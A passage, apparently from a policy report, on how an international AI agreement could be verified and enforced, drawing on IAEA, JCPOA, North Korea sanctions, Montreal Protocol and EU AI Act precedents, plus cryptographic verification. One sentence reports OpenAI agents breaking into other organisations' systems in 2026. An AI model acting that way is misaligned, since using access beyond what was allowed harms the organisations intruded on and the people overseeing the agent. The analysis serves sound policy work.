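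A party could also set off the triggers on purpose. Suppose inspectors can make 20 visits a year and would normally receive 20 alerts, but a country hiding one forbidden training run creates 40 more by running harmless jobs that look suspicious. If inspectors can't tell the 60 alerts apart, the chance that they visit the right site falls from 100% to a third. A rival could also falsify power data to send inspectors into a competitor's data centre. Existing treaties' penalties for abusive requests would not deter either trick, because they apply to the state that requested the inspection, and no state would have requested these.

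Governments would also object on sovereignty grounds. The test-ban treaty requires verification to respect the parties' sovereignty, and it takes account of constitutional limits on searches. Data centres usually belong to private companies. If a company refused entry, its government might need a warrant, and would then have to persuade a judge that an unexplained reading justified a search. States can consent to automatic inspections in advance by signing a treaty, but North Korea had consented to special inspections and still refused one.

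An automatic request for clarification would keep much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. After an anomaly, the operator would have to preserve its records and explain the reading, without any state having to make an accusation. If the explanation was inadequate, an inspection would follow unless a large majority of states voted to stop it, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could also use anomalies to choose some of their routine visits. An anomaly would then make a visit more likely but not certain, which would make decoys less useful and help conceal the exact trigger. Repeated unexplained alerts from one country should count against it, to discourage it from creating them deliberately.

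### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which is the closest thing they have to a clarification procedure for AI. The White House announced the channel at the end of President Xi's visit, along with a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

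The OpenAI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 show why such warnings could matter. If an American laboratory's agents got into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* says it is unclear how either government would persuade the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

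The channel has no way to check what the two sides tell each other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. Unlike a clarification request, which starts with a suspicion about someone else, a warning starts with a government's own admission, so a government with something to hide can stay silent.

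The announcements also did not specify which incidents require a warning. Experts who spoke to VOA in October suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, thought that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce frequent warnings about minor intrusions, while Chan's might delay a warning until after the harm had occurred.

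The United States and the Soviet Union set a more precise threshold in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. A threshold for AI incidents is harder to write because intrusions are common and their origin is often uncertain. Triolo also noted that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents to it.

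The next exchange in the dialogue was due by November, and it is unclear whether it took place as planned. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. According to VOA, the only specific result Bessent described was the unwritten understanding on human control of military decisions. Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue or an agreed definition of an incident.

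## Decisions on violations and settlement of disputes

Inspectors can report that a state has refused them entry, but the report has no consequences until a body with authority acts on it. That body usually consists of governments with interests of their own, so its voting rules can matter as much as the evidence. Since 2025, two such bodies with very different voting rules have considered Iran's nuclear programme.

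### The IAEA's finding against Iran

The case grew out of uranium particles that inspectors found at a Tehran warehouse in 2019. Iran never gave an explanation that the IAEA considered credible, and between June 2020 and November 2024 the agency's board passed five resolutions telling Iran to cooperate. On 12 June 2025 the board formally found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. According to SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 members voted for the finding, 3 voted against and 11 abstained.

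The board has 35 members but counts only the votes for and against, so the abstentions had no effect. Under a rule like the one the test-ban treaty uses for approving inspections, the finding would have needed 21 votes and would have failed.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which contains the full resolution, bases the board's finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. The board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. As with North Korea in 1993, the board could rely on the agency's own record of a refusal to cooperate.

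The resolution also stated that the case raised questions for the UN Security Council, but the board put off formally reporting it to the Council to leave room for talks between Iran and the United States. Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in.

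The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran has since accused both countries of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The vote probably did not cause the attack, since an air campaign on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare. But the sequence harms the agency, because a government that expects to be bombed after a finding has a reason to tell inspectors less.

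### The 2015 nuclear deal's dispute procedure

Iran's opponents had another route to sanctions. In 2015 Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, in return for relief from sanctions. The text, available from the German Federal Foreign Office, sets out a dispute procedure with short deadlines:

- A joint commission of the parties has 15 days to resolve a complaint.
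- The foreign ministers then have another 15 days. A three-member advisory board can give a non-binding opinion in the same period, alongside the ministers or instead of them.
- The joint commission has 5 more days to consider the board's opinion.

After these 35 days, a party that was still dissatisfied could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". Unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief, the old UN sanctions would return. Hickey (2020) calculated in *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* that the whole process could take as few as 65 days.

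This procedure, known as snapback, reversed the usual effect of a veto. New sanctions need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China could normally block sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, sanctions returned unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

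The deadlines were less strict than they looked because the deal allowed extensions by consensus, which suited governments that wanted to save it. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in January 2020, but Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* records that the talks were extended indefinitely on 4 February. The three countries did not notify the Security Council until August 2025.

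On 19 September 2025 a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran received only four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension, citing a new agreement between Iran and the IAEA on resuming cooperation. France replied that Iran had not met even its minimal demands, including openness about the location of its enriched uranium (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The extension also received four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

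### Sanctions without anyone to monitor them

Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*, they argue that the United States gave up its rights under the deal when it left in 2018 and that the Europeans had broken their commitments. In their view, the restrictions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when the Council's resolution on the deal was due to expire. Britain, France and the United States consider the sanctions binding on every UN member. The deal gave no court the authority to settle such a disagreement.

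The sanctions on Iran returned without a vote, but overseeing them requires the Council's agreement. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Council members could not agree on a chair for the Iran sanctions committee, so the committee could do nothing. Russia and China also rejected eight people whom the UN secretariat had proposed as expert monitors. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a resolution to extend the expert panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. The panel had formally existed for a year without any experts.

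The 2015 negotiators had therefore protected the decision from a veto, but a veto could still block the work of carrying it out. An AI agreement with automatic penalties should also give the monitors a budget and a mandate that continue unless a large majority votes to end them.

The IAEA board's separate case reached the Security Council only this autumn. In November 2025 the board again urged Iran to cooperate, and Iran cancelled its September agreement with the agency (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026).

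The board had last sent Iran's case to the Council in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes that the Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. Russia and China were willing to support those measures, but this time they joined Iran in condemning the referral. The Council met on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China could veto any penalty.

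In mid-November, the IAEA could not locate the near-weapons-grade uranium or about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material. Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit, but that talks on monitoring cannot proceed under threat of American attack (Daily Excelsior, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

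Iran reasonably argues that visiting bombed sites during a war is dangerous. It could still send the agency a written account of its uranium without letting inspectors in, although its fear that the information could leak to its attackers is hard to dismiss.

### The expert panel on North Korea

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in ten resolutions between 2006 and 2017, which still bind all UN members, according to a report on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. For almost 15 years from June 2009, a panel of experts investigated violations and usually published two reports a year. The panel could recommend action but not order it. Its reports went to a committee of all 15 Council members, which decided by consensus, so any member could block a decision.

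The panel's authority depended on its evidence. UN Security Council (2024), a draft resolution, refers to standards that a Council working group set out in 2006 for all such panels. Under these standards, experts should rely on authentic documents and their own observations where possible. If they cannot visit a place, they should look for several independent sources and give more weight to first-hand witnesses. Panels also normally ask governments and companies for a reply before naming them.

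Many of the DPRK Panel of Experts' investigations began with secret intelligence that governments shared after removing sensitive details. 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024) explains that the panel carefully corroborated this intelligence before publishing. Its findings then rested on separate evidence, as did the finding that followed Israel's tip about the Tehran warehouse. In the panel's last years, governments became less willing to share such intelligence.

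Ship movements were among the easiest to corroborate. The sanctions limit North Korea's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year, and smugglers often transfer oil between ships at sea. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. Suppose a tanker stops broadcasting in the East China Sea and reappears four days later. A satellite image from those days shows a ship with the same length and deck layout at the North Korean port of Nampo, and port records show that the tanker later floated higher in the water, as if it had unloaded.

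A broken transmitter could explain the gap, and two ships can look alike, but all three observations together are much harder to explain innocently. Experts can then use ownership records to identify who controlled the ship. They have to check these records carefully too, because some smugglers broadcast another ship's identity.

In March 2024, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen Council members voted for it, and China abstained. Russia said the sanctions were outdated and wanted the Council to set an end date for them. Western governments believed Russia cast the veto because the panel had begun to examine evidence that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Their explanation for the timing is more convincing, because Russia had agreed to renew the panel every year until then.

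The panel closed on 30 April 2024. The sanctions and the committee remain in place (UN Security Council, 2025), but the committee no longer has its own investigators. Outsiders took over some of the work. In November 2024 the Open Source Centre, a British research group, published satellite images of North Korean tankers visiting a Russian oil terminal 43 times in about eight months. It estimated that they had collected more than a million barrels, twice the annual limit.

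In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea. Russia would probably have tried to block such a report in the UN committee, but it had no vote in the new team. But the team consists only of the United States and its allies, so governments that distrust Washington can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a UN panel that included Russian and Chinese experts. The team should therefore publish as much of its evidence as it can, so that others can check the findings.

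Western governments may now copy this arrangement for Iran. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* mentions a possible monitoring team of France, Germany, Britain and the United States.

### How scientists found banned emissions of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol has handled violations with much less confrontation. In 2018 its parties learned that someone was making large amounts of CFC-11 that no country had reported. The gas, once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer, and the treaty had required all countries to end production by 2010, with minor exceptions.

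Scientists discovered the violation by measuring the air. CFC-11 breaks down slowly, so its concentration falls at a predictable rate if emissions are steady. They can estimate emissions with a simple balance:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of the gas and destroys 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, in a year. If the total falls by only 35,000 tonnes, people must have released 65,000 tonnes. Some of that comes legally from old foam and refrigerators, so such an estimate doesn't by itself prove new production.

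Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in May 2018 that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. Changes in air circulation could explain part of the slowdown, but the concentration had also risen in the northern hemisphere relative to the southern, which suggested a northern source. They concluded that new, unreported production was the likely cause.

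A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China. Stations on South Korean and Japanese islands recorded high concentrations when the wind came from there, and the researchers used weather models to work backwards to the source. Emissions from eastern China had increased by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because too few stations were close enough to other industrial regions.

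In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 in foam. From their statements, the motive for making CFC-11 was that it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. Air measurements could not have shown this motive, but they did show that the emissions were too large to come from a few small workshops.

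The parties to the Protocol discussed the findings in November 2018. They asked their scientific and technical panels for a full report and asked countries to share any relevant information. China inspected foam and chemical companies and tightened its enforcement. Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Researchers estimated that eastern China accounted for around 60% of the fall, with a wide margin of error.

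The recovery was quick once the evidence was public, though the emissions had gone on for about five years by then. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed. Public embarrassment and China's own enforcement may have been the main causes, but the treaty gave other governments a clear rule to cite and a regular meeting at which China had to respond.

### The Montreal Protocol's non-compliance committee

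The treaty also has a formal procedure, which nobody used against China over CFC-11. An Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each of the UN's five regions, reviews possible violations. A party can raise doubts about another party or report itself, and the secretariat can report a problem it notices. When one party complains about another, the accused party normally has three months to reply, and the secretariat must pass the case to the committee within six months of receiving the complaint.

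The committee looks for a cooperative solution and sends recommendations to the annual meeting of all parties, which decides. A country under review may not help draft or adopt the committee's recommendations on its own case. The meeting tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails. It can offer technical and financial help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, such as access to certain trade or funding.

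Russia's case shows how the parties can combine these tools. In 1995 it admitted that it could not stop using CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The parties offered support for a phase-out plan on the condition that the data improved, and they limited Russia's exports of the chemicals. They adopted this decision over Russia's objection. With foreign funding, Russia closed its CFC production in 2000.

The committee works best when a country's own reports reveal the problem, as Russia's did. China's reports showed no illegal production, and the committee has no inspectors to look for it. The CFC-11 case therefore depended on scientists who were not working for the treaty. They could detect the emissions because no country can keep its emissions out of the atmosphere, which everyone else can measure. Reviewers of AI will not have this advantage.

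### The European Commission's powers over AI companies

The European Union has the most developed decision procedure for frontier AI. Its executive, the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those rules took effect. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

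A case can begin with an alert from a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel can send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel has to explain its reasons, but the Commission does not have to act on the alert, and it can also start a case without one.

The Commission usually begins by requesting documents and information. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through a software interface or other means, including access to the source code.

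A company can't end the case by refusing access, because the Commission can fine it for that or for giving misleading information. The IAEA's approach to Iran was similar, but the Commission can also impose the penalty itself. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model or withdraw it from the European market.

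Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The 27 commissioners, one from each member state, then decide together. They usually agree without a vote, but if they do vote, a majority of 14 is enough. The company can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Going to court doesn't automatically suspend the decision.

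The powers were four months old in December 2026, too new to have a track record on fines. Cases under the EU's other technology laws suggest the likely pace. The Commission took 13 months to fine Apple and Meta under its competition rules for large digital platforms, and almost two years to fine the social network X under its rules on online content. A developer may replace an AI model several times in that period. The Commission will therefore need to request information and restrict a dangerous model much faster than it imposes fines.

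### Comparing the decision rules

| Who decides | Votes needed | Speed | Can the accused block it? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA board | Majority of votes cast | No deadline; over six years from the 2019 samples to the finding on Iran, and 15 more months to the referral | No | Demands for action, loss of agency assistance, referral to the Security Council |
| Security Council, new sanctions | 9 of 15, with no veto | No deadline | Yes, if it is a permanent member or has one as an ally | Sanctions binding on all UN members |
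| Snapback under the Iran deal | None; sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep the relief | 30 days, or 65 with the dispute procedure | No, but its allies obstructed the follow-up | The previous UN sanctions |
| Montreal Protocol parties | Consensus, or two-thirds if that fails | Up to six months to reach the committee, then an annual meeting | No | Help, a caution, loss of treaty rights |
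| European Commission | Majority of 27 commissioners | No fixed limit; one to two years in similar cases | No, but it can go to court | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal of a model |

A procedure that the accused cannot block is useful mainly when the body that makes the decision can also enforce it. The IAEA board made two decisions that Iran opposed, but the board cannot impose economic sanctions, and the Council, which can, was divided. The Commission can act against a large company because it controls access to a market the company wants. An AI treaty body would probably be more like the IAEA board than the Commission, since powerful governments are unlikely to let it punish them directly.

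Fast automatic decisions can rule out smaller penalties. Under snapback, the complainants had to choose between restoring every old UN sanction and restoring none, which may be one reason they waited more than five years. A body that can choose among several penalties can impose a mild one before the violation becomes serious.

### Why courts and arbitration are rarely used

Governments have hardly ever taken arms control disputes to court, although some agreements allow it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets parties refer a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both agree, but an accused government has little reason to agree to a case it might lose. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement provides for arbitration by a three-member tribunal. But it excludes the decisions a state would most want to contest, which are the board's findings that the agency is unable to verify that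 the state diverted no nuclear material.

In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, filed cases at the International Court of Justice accusing nine nuclear-armed states of failing to pursue disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because those three had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. In 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without ruling on the disarmament claims. In the British case, the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

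Evidence is another obstacle. Governments are as reluctant to show secret intelligence to judges as to other states. The court's high standard of proof for the gravest charges also favours a state that blocks inspectors. Proceedings take years, but a state that thinks its rival is building a weapon wants to respond within weeks.

Courts work better in the EU because member states and companies cannot opt out of their jurisdiction, and governments carry out the rulings. An international AI agreement could still use judges or arbitrators for narrower questions. In the Iran case, for example, a quick ruling on whether the European countries had the right to trigger snapback might have settled whether the sanctions were in force. Arbitrators could have decided the question from the text of the deal and the public record, without secret intelligence. Russia or China might have ignored an unfavourable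 ruling, but they would have found it harder to persuade other governments to do the same.

### Assistance and punishment

Scholars have argued for decades about whether punishment or help is the better response to violations. Abram and Antonia Chayes, in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), held that most violations result from unclear rules, a lack of money or skills, or changes that take longer than expected. They favoured discussion and help because punishment does little about any of these causes. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states often comply because treaties require little of them. They argued that when a treaty requires real sacrifice, states are more tempted to cheat and punishment is more necessary.

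Both views fit part of the evidence. Russia lacked the money to replace CFCs in time, and support helped it to comply. North Korea smuggled oil deliberately, and technical advice would not have stopped it. A reviewer can't always tell whether a party is unable or unwilling to comply, since a party cheating deliberately may claim that it lacks the means. The parties handled this sensibly in Russia's case by tying the support to better data, which also made it easier to notice if Russia wasn't keeping to its plan.

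For a rich AI company, a fine may not be enough either. Suppose that a company has a turnover of €40 billion and can earn an extra €500 million by releasing a model before it has finished the required safety work. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion. If the company puts its chance of receiving that fine at 30%, the expected cost is:

0.30 × €1.2 billion = €360 million

The early release would still be profitable on average. It would stop being profitable if the chance of a fine exceeded about 42%, so better detection could deter the company even without a higher maximum fine. Withdrawal from the European market would be a stronger threat, but it would also hurt European customers, and the Commission may hesitate to use it.

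Losing trade can also put pressure on governments. Revill and colleagues point out that the chemical treaty bars its members from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it, which gives those countries an economic reason to join and comply. Members of an AI agreement could similarly make sales of advanced chips conditional on compliance. The threat would have less effect on a country that already cannot buy the best chips, as China largely cannot under American export controls. To gain influence over such a country, the members might first have to offer it chip access that they could later withdraw.

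## Protecting secrets while sharing evidence

Iran fears that an account of its uranium could leak to its attackers. Much other monitoring evidence is also useful to an enemy, so a state may refuse to share it even when it has broken no rule.

### Coe and Vaynman's argument

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the risk of exposing secrets through monitoring. A state could relieve its rival's fear of secret cheating, the more familiar explanation, by letting the rival look wherever it liked, but it usually refuses because the rival would see too much else. Monitoring therefore has to be likely enough to catch cheating without giving the monitoring state a military advantage worth exploiting.

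Their model shows how much detection a deal needs. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, a state has no reason to arm in secret if:

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the state loses if the deal collapses, G is its gain from the new weapons, and k is what the effort costs. The model assumes that a successful effort becomes known, which is why λ also appears on the left. If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, monitors need to detect at least 44% of unfinished efforts.

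More access raises τ, but it also reveals more to the monitoring state. Suppose the deal requires detecting at least 44% of efforts, but access that detects more than 30% would reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather break the deal and attack. No level of access then suits both sides. If a more selective instrument raises that limit to 60%, any detection level from 44% to 60% will work, so monitoring doesn't have to be perfect.

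Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. The CIA penetrated UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors had good reason to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq obstructed inspections of such sites even after it had suspended its programmes, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

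Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That conclusion is too strong, since Iraq was cooperating better by early 2003 and the United States invaded before the inspectors had finished.

The argument also explains some more ordinary failures. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. France, which relied on a British guarantee against German attack, might then have stopped trusting it. By contrast, limits on large warships needed no inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the shipyard.

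### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied why the problem is worse for some technologies. Mark Daley's essay in War on the Rocks uses their comparison of missiles with biological weapons. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and looks unlike anything civilian. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and it may be in a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets.

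Two properties, both present in biotechnology, account for the difference. Inspectors need closer access when outsiders cannot easily tell military from civilian use, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology has many uses.

Daley puts AI data centres in between. They are big industrial sites that need chips, power and cooling, but one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Vaynman and Volpe were pessimistic about AI because the purpose of a military system may be visible only in its code. A limit on the size of training runs is more promising, because reviewers must establish how much a cluster computed but often don't need to know what for.

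Governments could also keep secrets physically separate from the places inspectors visit. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. Inspectors could then enter a commercial data centre without seeing intelligence work. The separate military site would still need some monitoring, because otherwise it would be the obvious place to cheat.

### What narrow records reveal

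Suppose a treaty requires a laboratory to report only the start date, end date and hash of each large training run. After a year, a reviewer might see runs of two or three weeks at regular intervals, followed by one of 100 days. The short runs were probably experiments and the long one a new flagship model. If the laboratory released its previous flagship four months after training it, a rival can estimate when the new one will be released.

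Figures on available computing time reveal how reliable a country's machines are. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips can work for at most 7.2 million hours. If their operator reports 6.5 million available hours in March and 5.4 million in June, availability has fallen from about 90% to 75%. A rival that had blocked exports of spare parts would learn that the embargo was working.

Reporting only totals hides less about individual sites than it seems to. A government might report a single national total to conceal how much it uses a military data centre. But if that total rises by 700,000 chip-hours in the month when satellite images show the site starting up, and no other site has changed, the reviewer can work out the site's use by subtracting the previous month's total.

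Stored records may reveal more later, as analysis improves and new information can be combined with them. A power recording that now shows only that a chip was training might one day allow a better program to identify the model's design. Anyone who gets a copy of a stolen model can compute its hash and look up when the laboratory trained it.

Deleting the records early would limit this risk, but an accused party may need them to defend itself. The operator could keep the originals while the treaty body keeps only hashes, which would reveal any change to the originals.

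Daley expects these fears to reinforce one another. A party worried about spying will supply less data, and the other side, still in doubt, will demand more access. Better analysis software can increase both worries.

### Ways to limit what reviewers see

Negotiators can choose among several remedies, none of which removes the need for trust.

| Remedy | What the reviewer learns | What stays hidden | What someone must still trust |
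|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection with unrelated equipment covered | Whether the visible equipment matches the declaration | Covered machines, screens and papers | Nothing banned is under the covers |
| Limits set by the agency that supplied intelligence | A lead, such as a site and a date | The source and how it was tapped | The agency has not invented the evidence or left out what contradicts it |
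| Report on compliance only | Yes or no for each rule | Everything else the monitor saw | The monitor is honest and has kept spies out |
| Cryptographic commitment | A file shown later is the one registered earlier | The file, until its owner reveals it | The owner registered the right file |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated claim about a computation is true | The model and data | The claim covers the right computation, and the proof software is sound |
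| Jointly trusted computer | The result of an agreed test | The model, code and data | The hardware has no hidden flaw, and the owner supplied the real data |

**Covering equipment.** The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers during a challenge inspection, but the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it covers is unrelated to the suspicion. In a data centre, an operator could hide its network layout while inspectors read the serial numbers on the chips. Covering equipment works for counting chips but much less well for finding out what they compute, because the evidence and the secret are inside the same machine.

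A selective instrument can sometimes provide evidence of compliance without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. It later designed a sensor for the exit of a Soviet missile factory that would identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes another device for verifying the ban, a neutron detector that distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked identical but had different warhead arrangements.

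The host of such a device worries that it secretly records more than it displays, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it. They can reduce both risks by building several copies and choosing at random which to use and which to take apart. The same precaution would suit a power meter in an AI data centre.

**Protecting intelligence sources.** An agency that shares intelligence usually restricts who may see it and how they may use it. These restrictions are reasonable because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, publishing proof of cheating can cost a state its ability to detect the next violation. But they leave other governments with little to check, as the American accusation over Russia's 9M729 missile showed. Baker and colleagues also rate national intelligence as harder for third parties to verify.

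A third party could see everything and tell the other side only whether the inspected state had kept the rules. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that, in principle, this avoids the conflict between transparency and security. In practice, the other side may fear that the third party will keep quiet about cheating, and the inspected state may fear that spies will join the third party's staff, as they reportedly did in Iraq.

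Article X of a draft AI treaty, published on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tries to address both fears. The accuser and the inspected party must each approve the inspection team. The team shares only what is "pertinent to the treaty", which leaves it a good deal of discretion.

Even yes-or-no answers leak information if reviewers can choose the questions. Each well-chosen question about whether a training run exceeded a given size halves the range of possible sizes, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The parties should therefore fix the size threshold in advance and limit how often anyone can ask.

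**Cryptographic commitments.** A party makes a commitment by handing over the hash of a file while keeping the file. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which a chip's firmware regularly saves the model's weights during training and sends a hash of them to a server the verifier trusts. The operator then cannot invent a new history if inspectors later ask about that training run. Adding a secret random number to each file before hashing it prevents outsiders from matching a stolen model to an old record. But if the operator hashed the wrong file, the error will go undetected until someone reruns the training.

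**Zero-knowledge proofs.** With these proofs, a reviewer can confirm that a claim is true without learning anything beyond the claim, according to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026). A simple example involves a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind inspector who cannot tell them apart. She hides them behind her back, decides whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the host whether she did. A host who sees no difference will guess correctly half the time, so the chance of passing 20 rounds by luck is:

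(1/2)^20 ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

The inspector is now confident that the balls differ in colour, but she still doesn't know which one is red.

For AI, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an output, proofs that each training step used the registered data and weights, and proofs that the training had some property, such as a privacy safeguard. In the scheme of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), outsiders see whether the training followed the rules, along with the budgets and short digests of the models, data and rules. The training examples and step-by-step calculations stay hidden. If the developer adds forbidden data or skips a step, the proof will almost certainly fail.

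The obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls training substantially harder to prove than a model's output, because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness and takes far more computation. The proof methods still have to scale beyond toy examples. Shavit judged zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for the training runs he had in mind.

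Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true for small computations, but not yet for frontier training. A proof about one declared run also doesn't rule out a second, undeclared one. Still, support for cryptographic proofs in both China and the West could make them easier to negotiate.

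**Jointly trusted computers.** Until such proofs become practical, the parties could run an agreed test on a computer they both trust. One side supplies its private model and data, and the other sees only the result. Lawfare points out that human inspectors remember what they see, whereas engineers can write code that keeps and transmits only the answer. The jointly verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would serve this purpose.

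Such a computer has to give correct results and keep secrets, and a precaution that helps with one can make the other harder. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends repeating each test on several different computers. If an American and a Chinese machine give the same answer, a false result would require flaws in both. But each machine holds the secret, and a flaw in either could leak it. The paper therefore also recommends cutting the machines off from outside networks and wiping their memory.

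### Letting the inspected party check the monitors

Under all these remedies, the inspected party needs some assurance that reviewers have kept to the limits. Daley proposes a requirement called filterability, under which the inspected party can verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. A technical body would state what each monitoring channel can reveal beyond the compliance claim. It would also test whether someone could learn secrets by asking repeated questions or combining the answers with other data, and it would limit how long records could be kept.

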